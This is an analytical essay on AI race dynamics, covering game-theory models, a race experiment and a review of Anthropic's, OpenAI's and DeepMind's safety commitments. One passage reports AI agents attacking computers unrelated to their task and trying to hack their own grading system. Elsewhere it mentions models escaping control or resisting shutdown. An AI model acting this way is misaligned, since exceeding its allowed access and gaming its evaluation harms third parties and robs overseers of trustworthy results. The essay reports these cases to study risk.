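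Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because it could later use part of its lead to work on safety. In the model, too, a larger lead makes for a safer winner. But the model treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out what happens when one team's attempt to pull ahead makes the others speed up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the plan works only if the US government wants to use its lead for safety and China doesn't attack before that lead becomes decisive.

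*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar result without assuming that developers calculate anything. In its model, teams copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones, but each runs a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is near and much larger than any income along the way, all teams would be better off safe if r is above 1 − 1/s. But unsafe behaviour spreads whenever r is below 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from any safe team it meets. If unsafe behaviour makes a team 50 per cent faster, it spreads against everyone's interest when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent.

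With more than two teams, this range widens, and the zone in which safety spreads without help disappears. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. The other teams learn from its win to be reckless, so p itself rises with the number of developers.

Han and colleagues assumed that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* and found far less unsafe development when a few teams have many connections and most have few. Arranging the teams in a regular grid made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the unequal number of connections. The AI industry looks more like the unequal case because a handful of companies dominate it. But the conditional step requires only one unsafe team, which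 can exist even in a network where most teams are safe.

### One decision worked by hand

In both models, every team builds and chooses only how carefully to do so. An example with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on when a developer can also choose not to build.

Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would avoid disaster with probability 0.8, and its rival's with probability 0.5. It values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 0.6, because the rival would control the result. If nobody builds, the outcome is worth 0.9 to it. This developer sees the danger and would rather nobody built, since 0.9 is more than the 0.8 it expects from building.

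Assume first that building stops the rival from building too. Waiting is worth 0.9 if the rival also waits, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if the rival builds. If the rival builds with probability q, waiting is worth

0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q

This falls below 0.8 when q is above 1/6. So a developer that prefers a world without AGI does better by building it if it thinks its rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to do so.

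If the rival may still build afterwards, the world has to survive both systems. Suppose the developer's payoff after surviving stays at 1 whatever the rival does. Building is then worth

0.8(1 − q + 0.5q) = 0.8 − 0.4q

and it beats waiting only if q is above 1/2. If a second AGI would also eat into the developer's winnings, so that surviving both systems is worth only 0.8, the threshold rises to 5/6. At 0.75 or less, building never pays.

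Suppose the rival sees the situation the same way, with the roles reversed, and that building first stops the other. If each thinks the other is 10 per cent likely to build, waiting is worth 0.84 to both, and both wait. If each puts the chance at 30 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.72, and both try to build first. The technology and the developers' values are the same in both cases. In the second, both try to build because each thinks the other is more likely to, and each can later cite the other's attempt as proof that it was right.

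So the conditional step is a forecast that is more likely to come true if developers believe it. A developer that accepts it puts q close to 1, well past either of the first two thresholds.

Extra rivals also raise p, because they give each developer a stronger reason to build. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 19 per cent. That is above the 1/6 threshold, so the developer should build. With only three such rivals, the chance would be below 1/6 and the developer would wait.

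A single reckless developer can have the same effect. Suppose one developer has a 20 per cent chance of building regardless of what the others do, and nine cautious ones have the payoffs in the example. If building first stops everyone else, all nine do better to build, and the chance that someone builds rises from 20 per cent to near certainty. If building first stops nobody and the nine's payoff after surviving stays at 1, the threshold is 1/2, and they can all hold back as long as they trust one another to, which keeps the chance at 20 per cent.

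Much therefore depends on whether finishing first would stop the other developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt it. An AI only slightly better than a rival's may not give its owner control over that rival. States can steal finished models, and the leading companies' security falls well short of what it would take to stop them. A country that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They accept that very rapid progress, with each AI helping to build the next, could still open a large gap, but think it would also make the leading system harder for anyone to control. If they are right about leads, caution is easier to justify than the 1/6 threshold suggests, but a developer that wrongly expects a decisive lead will still act on that threshold.

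### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Two sides that trust each other can therefore avoid racing in an assurance game without changing what they want, while in a prisoner's dilemma trust only makes racing more tempting.

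The developer in the worked example faces an assurance game. Waiting has a higher payoff than building (0.9 versus 0.8) if the rival is sure to wait, but building has the higher payoff (0.4 versus 0.3) if the rival is sure to build and nothing can stop it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change one state's payoffs in three steps. They first lower the payoff for both sides racing, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive lead. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because cooperation could reduce the risks further.

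| Outcome for one state | Starting point | Higher risks | Smaller prize | Gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows an assurance game. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, but if they are taken literally, a developer does better by holding back unless its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

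In the column before it, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so it can never regret having raced. The case for restraint therefore depends entirely on the final step, from 3 to 5, which assumes that governments could achieve something valuable together. That is a reasonable hope, with some precedents from the Cold War, but a government that doubts it will still see a reason to race.

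In either case, states' beliefs about each other matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no true race to AGI, since governments had invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They warned that a state which races to be safe may convince its opponent that racing is necessary. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues similarly found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They noted that much of the lobbying that describes a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour them. If belief in a race spreads anyway, they think China may feel compelled to join in.

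China's public conduct is weak evidence about what it might be doing in secret. Even if a government isn't racing to build AGI, its companies, which have different incentives, may be. Peace between two states would remove one strong reason to build AGI, but the commercial reasons would remain.

### The suicide region

Someone might expect that a large enough disaster would frighten every developer into waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race it would not. Two players can each deploy an AGI of value V, at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the player that deploys first (the leader) takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

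Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however terrible the disaster would be. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A player in this range deploys despite expecting a loss, because it expects to lose even more by coming second.

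If π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 200, the suicide region runs from V = 10 to V = 60. At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 24 and the follower 40, so each developer would rather lead. Doubling D to 400 leaves the lower limit at 10 but raises the upper one to 110, so a worse disaster widens the region. Tan also predicts that a limited accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

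The algebra is right, but it depends on substantial assumptions. The two players are identical, they suffer equally from a disaster, and the second to deploy gets almost nothing. Most importantly, Tan calculates the follower's payoff as if the other player will deploy, and never compares leading with a world in which nobody deploys. In the worked decision, this amounts to setting q at 1, which removes the 0.9 from the calculation. The model therefore assumes the conditional step and can't be evidence for it. It does explain why a race is so hard to stop once each side no longer expects the other to hold back.

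Tan acknowledges that a different starting point leads to a different conclusion. In a model that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published through the research organisation RAND in 2025, two players decide, before any race begins, whether to race. Restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. An accident might also matter more in that model than Tan allows, because it could lower each side's estimate of how likely the other is to build.

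The race models agree that making losing less bad would help. In Tan's model, a developer has no reason to go first if the follower is guaranteed half of the prize. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 83 to 70 per cent if five teams pledge half the prize to causes that each team values at 0.8. Such a promise is hard to make believable, because a developer that won the prize might have the power to break it.

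### An experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. There were at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won a prize worth £2.

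A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the treatment, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that risk. On average, players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent treatment, 55.8 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment.

Results for the two higher risks, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare, were almost the same (a standardised effect of 0.03). Results for the lowest risk differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that treatment later, and 69 per cent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of players in the treatment with a 60 per cent risk. The treatments did not differ significantly in regressions that controlled for nationality and other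 traits. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either.

The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After two safe choices, players who were behind seemed more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate was in the opposite direction. All of these patterns come from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading them as cause and effect.

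The rules may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a single unsafe choice carried a risk of only 10 per cent and was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. Losers kept their earnings, so one player's recklessness could never ruin the other. The two players also could not agree to call off the race. The experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's recklessness by being reckless themselves, but it can't show whether a company's directors would do the same if they thought the result might kill everyone, including them.

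### Would anyone who believed in the danger build?

One objection is that nobody who truly believed in the danger would build, because winning is worthless if it kills the winner. This is correct for a developer certain that AGI means disaster whoever builds it, and for some that are less certain. In the worked decision, waiting is worth 0.3 even if the rival is sure to build, so a developer that gave its own AGI only a 25 per cent chance of avoiding disaster would still wait.

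But people who take the danger seriously disagree about its size. A developer that puts the risk from its own system at 20 per cent believes in the danger by any ordinary standard, yet the example shows that it may still build. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, which leaves them open to the unilateralist's curse.

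Private gain, such as money, fame or power, can also outweigh the danger. If it makes success worth 1.2 to a developer instead of 1, building is worth 0.96, and the developer builds even if it is sure that nobody else will. A developer also has little reason to count other people's losses. In Tan's example, deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader at V = 60, but the threshold would be 110 if the leader had to count the follower's losses as well as its own. The model leaves out the rest of humanity, who are in neither company nor government.

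The hardest motive to answer is the fear that a worse developer will win. If a developer thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the threshold for building in the worked decision falls from 1/6 to 1/9. If the rival is also sure to build, any chance of success is worth taking. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to losing to an adversary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this ranking may be mistaken, since human extinction could be far worse than a rival's dominance.

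Concern about safety can become a reason to hurry. In Tan's example, a disaster causes a loss of 200. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.5. Even if the AGI had no commercial value, the developer would have a reason to deploy first, because its expected loss would be 48, against 100 if the rival deployed instead. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the loss, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to rush. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has justified competing by the need for a better alternative to other developers' AI.

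If two rival developers each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is mistaken, but both have the same reason to build AGI first. Convincing developers that AGI is dangerous will therefore not be enough to stop them if each believes its own AGI will be an exception.

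## How careful developers differ from reckless ones

Rival developers can't all be right that their own AGI would be the safe one, but one of them might be. Whether that would help depends on what being careful involves. Here, a careful developer is one that would delay or stop if it could not show that its system was safe enough. A reckless developer would go ahead anyway, whether because it doubted the danger, was ambitious or feared its rivals. Careful and reckless developers differ in at least five ways, and a developer can be careful in some and reckless in others.

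### Five differences

Developers disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices in building AI can make the risks very small, so the chance of disaster is not fixed like a roll of the dice. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this claim without arguing for it, and that nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

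Developers also differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and accepts up to 5, while another puts it at 20 per cent and accepts up to 25. Both would build, but a third that also puts it at 20 per cent and accepts only 5 would stop. The second and third developers could describe the danger identically, so it is hard to predict a developer's conduct from its public worry unless it also states how much risk would be too much, and few developers give a number. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, which leaves room for very different standards.

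Developers also differ in effort and skill. If the third developer's safety team cut its estimate from 20 per cent to 4, the developer would go ahead. Good safety work can therefore make a developer more likely to build AGI, which is an improvement only if the new estimate is right. Outsiders can see effort more easily than skill. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, about three months early. That is evidence of skill at one task, but it gives little indication of whether the company could control an AGI.

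Developers also differ in how well they prevent theft and how they react when a rival goes ahead. Some would stop anyway, some would stop only if the rival did, and some would speed up.

The five differences affect different parts of the argument for catastrophe:

| Difference | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Belief about the risk | The chance that this developer builds dangerous AGI |
| Risk it accepts | The chance that this developer builds dangerous AGI |
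| Effort and skill | The chance of catastrophe if it does |
| Security against theft | How many others become able to run dangerous AGI |
| Response to rivals | How far its decision depends on other developers |

Only a developer's beliefs, the risk it accepts and its response to rivals directly affect the conditional step, that if several developers can build dangerous AGI, some will. A developer that firmly intends to build it makes this step true even if it has an excellent safety team, though the team may make the third premise, that catastrophe would follow, less likely.

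### Three hard cases

A developer may sincerely intend to stop if the risk exceeds 5 per cent, but estimate the risk at 3 per cent when it is actually 30. It then exposes the world to as much danger as a rival that knows the risk is 30 per cent and doesn't care. The sincere developer is better only because it would stop if someone showed it the mistake in time.

Recent experience suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that nobody should dismiss this as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

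Developers may also be unable to tell when they have reached a danger point. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

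A developer that has to convince only itself can meet the definition of "careful" and still be badly wrong. Outside reviewers could catch some of these mistakes. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review if the assessment covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, can also request one.

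A careful developer might train a dangerous AGI, find that it can't make the system safe, and lock it away. Someone could still steal the model and remove any safeguards it had. A RAND report cited by Anthropic found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". While that remains true, developers can't rely on withholding a dangerous AGI from release and have to avoid training it in the first place.

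Another kind of developer builds only because it expects others to. It counts as reckless under the definition used here, since fear of rivals leads it to go ahead without showing that its system is safe. But unlike an ambitious developer, it would hold back if its rivals did. Outsiders who saw several developers building couldn't tell from that alone which kind they were, or whether an agreement would stop them.

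### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a good test of how far a careful developer's promises can be relied on, because it made an unusually explicit one and then withdrew it. The policy it announced in September 2023 required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its AI outgrew the company's ability to follow the safety procedures.

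Anthropic's restrictions had an exception from the start, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic might loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor were developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the exception, previously an emergency measure, now covered ordinary competition with a less careful rival. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to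 the world. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add little risk. It said that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. The company blamed a collective action problem, arguing that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least protected developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

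Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its evidence was too ambiguous to be convincing. Government policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards planned for later might be impossible without help from others. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

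The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps existing safeguards in place but moves stronger protection against theft by states into the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's AI systems pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it has to explain in a report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

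This kind of reasoning can be correct for each developer and still lead to disaster. Suppose five developers each create an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total chance is 41 per cent. If any one of them stopped, it would fall only to 34 per cent, so each can truthfully claim to add less than 7 percentage points. Each developer's contribution looks smaller when its rivals are more dangerous. With four rivals at 50 per cent each, a fifth developer with a 10 per cent risk adds less than 1 point.

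### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
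| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

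"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if AI progress ran at twice its previous rate, plausibly because AI was automating research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that progress has to accelerate overall, so a large speedup from AI would not count if other factors slowed research enough to leave the total rate unchanged.

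The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. This is when a race is most dangerous, but Anthropic has no commitment to delay because it has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause, but it always had that freedom, as does every other developer.

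Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause under the old policy would also have been a believable sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Anthropic won't have the same effect by reporting the danger while carrying on. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

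Other critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) that people had relied on the company's promises, and that withdrawing them made it harder for AI companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in the future. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, and that he never claimed they wouldn't change.

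Ruben Bloom, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, sees a pattern in Anthropic's conduct. In 2022, Anthropic employees reassured him that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they pointed to the policy instead, and then the policy changed too. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the company may never have strictly promised not to advance the frontier.

Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise. This seems fair, and the distinction between dropping an unworkable policy and breaking a promise matters for predicting what developers will do. Anthropic's promise always had formal exceptions, so the company did not simply break a binding rule. But it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep, and gave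 competition as a main reason. Anyone who rejects the conditional step because of voluntary promises should expect other developers to face the same pressure at the same stage.

### A delay of six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to better protect its models against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others.

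The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and stopped using models to help develop their successors in the first 14 days after training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying such measures had led to "costly delays".

This is better evidence of caution than a written policy, because Anthropic gave up time in a competitive market when no public emergency forced it to. It also shows that a company can pause even when its policy doesn't require it. But it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing its place for good. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect a six-week delay to do much harm.

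Mowshowitz said in April that he would admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period despite significant harm to its own interests. A six-week delay, with an option to extend it, is too short to show whether he was wrong.

### What other developers have said and done

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reserved the right to adjust their safeguards based on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that this had happened and determine that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own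 measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's second exception because it requires an actual release and sets a minimum for the company's own safeguards. That minimum would offer little protection if the rival had almost no safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause sets no comparable minimum, and Anthropic's current policy hardly needs an exception, since the company no longer promises to meet the strictest standards alone. All three companies' plans therefore depend partly on what their least careful serious rival does, which is a reason not to treat their decisions as independent.

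The companies' leaders say publicly that they would like to slow down together. When Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

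Musk's distinction is important because a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use can still escape control, help build a stronger successor or be stolen. Holding back releases does not stop anyone from building dangerous AGI.

These leaders have said less about what they would do alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested early in 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulation. Some of them may not want even a joint pause. Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the leaders mean what they say, they are closer to the players of an assurance game than to reckless developers, but they risk little by supporting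 a collective slowdown before anyone has offered terms.

Comparisons across a wider group of developers suggest large differences. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

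These grades are a year old, and they reward companies that publish a lot about their work, so a developer that took safety seriously but published little would score badly. They mostly measure visible effort and can't show whether a company's safeguards would control an AGI or what its board would do if a rival were about to finish first. The ranking is still relevant to the conditional step because the least cautious developer matters most. If the grades are even roughly right, improving safety at the top three companies would do less to prevent the first dangerous AGI than restraining whichever of the others can build one.

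### How much time a lead provides

A careful developer in the lead could use the time before anyone else built AGI to make its own system safe. How long it would have depends on how far behind the next developer is. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

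This comes from the head of a competing company, and it describes models rather than complete AGI projects. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. The gap could also shrink to almost nothing if a follower stole the leader's model. Once a follower publishes a model for anyone to download, everyone with enough chips to run it catches up at the same time.

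Even if the estimate is right, the lead is shorter than safety might require. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve alignment. No American developer has a lead that long over its American rivals. If a company with a three-month lead paused for a year, it would spend the last nine months behind at least one competitor. The lead is also too short for some of the modest measures Amodei proposes. He wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to develop the next one, and one such wait would use up most of a three-month lead. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days.

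The short lag also limits Anthropic's main remaining commitment to delay, which applies only while the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have such evidence.

### Whether it matters who builds first

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the frontier makes the industry safer. Others can copy its safety methods, and it can tell governments and the public about the risks. It also competes with other companies for staff. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

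In its simplest form, though, the argument is that a careful developer should build AGI so that someone worse doesn't. In the earlier worked decision, where the careful developer's AGI has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival's has 50 per cent, this doesn't justify building if the rival will build regardless. If the careful developer stays out, the world's chance of avoiding disaster is 50 per cent. If it builds first and the rival builds later, the world has to survive both systems, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

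So the careful developer has to change what the rival does, as well as being safer. In this example, building first helps if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of stopping the rival altogether, or if it raises the rival's chance of avoiding disaster from 0.5 to more than 0.625, perhaps by giving it better safety methods. Either could happen, but a lead of a few months leaves little time. And if the rival is building only because the careful developer is, staying out could prevent both systems.

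A much more pessimistic view is common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. On this view, it hardly matters who builds AGI first, because nobody yet knows how to build it safely. The most responsible developer might avoid destroying the world, perhaps by never using its AGI for anything ambitious. But unless it could safely use the AGI to stop other developers from destroying the world, it would have achieved no more than if it had shut down, which is a far more reliable way to avoid causing the disaster.

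If this pessimism is right, the careful developer's advantage is too small to justify racing. Suppose its AGI would have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival's would have a 1 per cent chance. Even if the careful developer were certain to finish first and stop the rival, racing would improve the chance of avoiding disaster by only 4 percentage points. Almost any chance of a lasting halt would be worth more. This also weakens Anthropic's collective action argument. A pause by the most responsible company would let a less responsible one take the lead, but that would be a small loss if neither could make AGI safe, and even a few months' delay might give governments time to act.

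The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort and skill can achieve. If good methods can make AGI fairly safe, it matters a lot whether the first developer has and uses them, but if no available method works, good intentions make little difference once a developer has decided to build. Nobody has shown which is true. Amodei can point out that safeguards reduce many of the dangers of existing systems. Mowshowitz agrees that they solve most of the practical problems of today's AI, but he thinks even the best practices Anthropic offers others to copy are badly inadequate for superintelligence. Success with systems that people can still test and switch off is only weak evidence that safeguards will work on systems that might resist both.

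The step from "several developers can build dangerous AGI" to "some will" does not depend on which developer builds it. If Anthropic builds it to stop someone worse from doing so, that still counts as a developer building dangerous AGI.

### Whether a lead speeds up the rest

Amodei says Anthropic can do more to pull other companies towards better practices if it leads, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals see what is possible, raise money to match it and work faster. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind, so Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all of its influence.

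Suppose that without a careful developer at the frontier, a reckless one would build AGI in 36 months. A careful company enters, reaches the same point in 24 months, and spurs the reckless one to finish in 30. The careful company now has a six-month lead to use for safety work, but governments, safety researchers and the public have six months less to prepare. The trade is worthwhile only if the company's six months with a nearly finished AGI do more good than the lost six months would have.

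Amodei's partial answer is that not all time is equally useful. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of capable models from the weak ones they had then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If so, earlier acceleration may have done less harm than it seems, because safety researchers could not have used the lost time well. But governments could have used those years to write laws and negotiate with one another, which does not require powerful models to study.

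Nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic, so it is hard to test which effect has been larger. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its November delay, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to letting AI systems build their own successors. Amodei replies that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims could be true, because a company can make sacrifices for safety and still make its rivals go faster.

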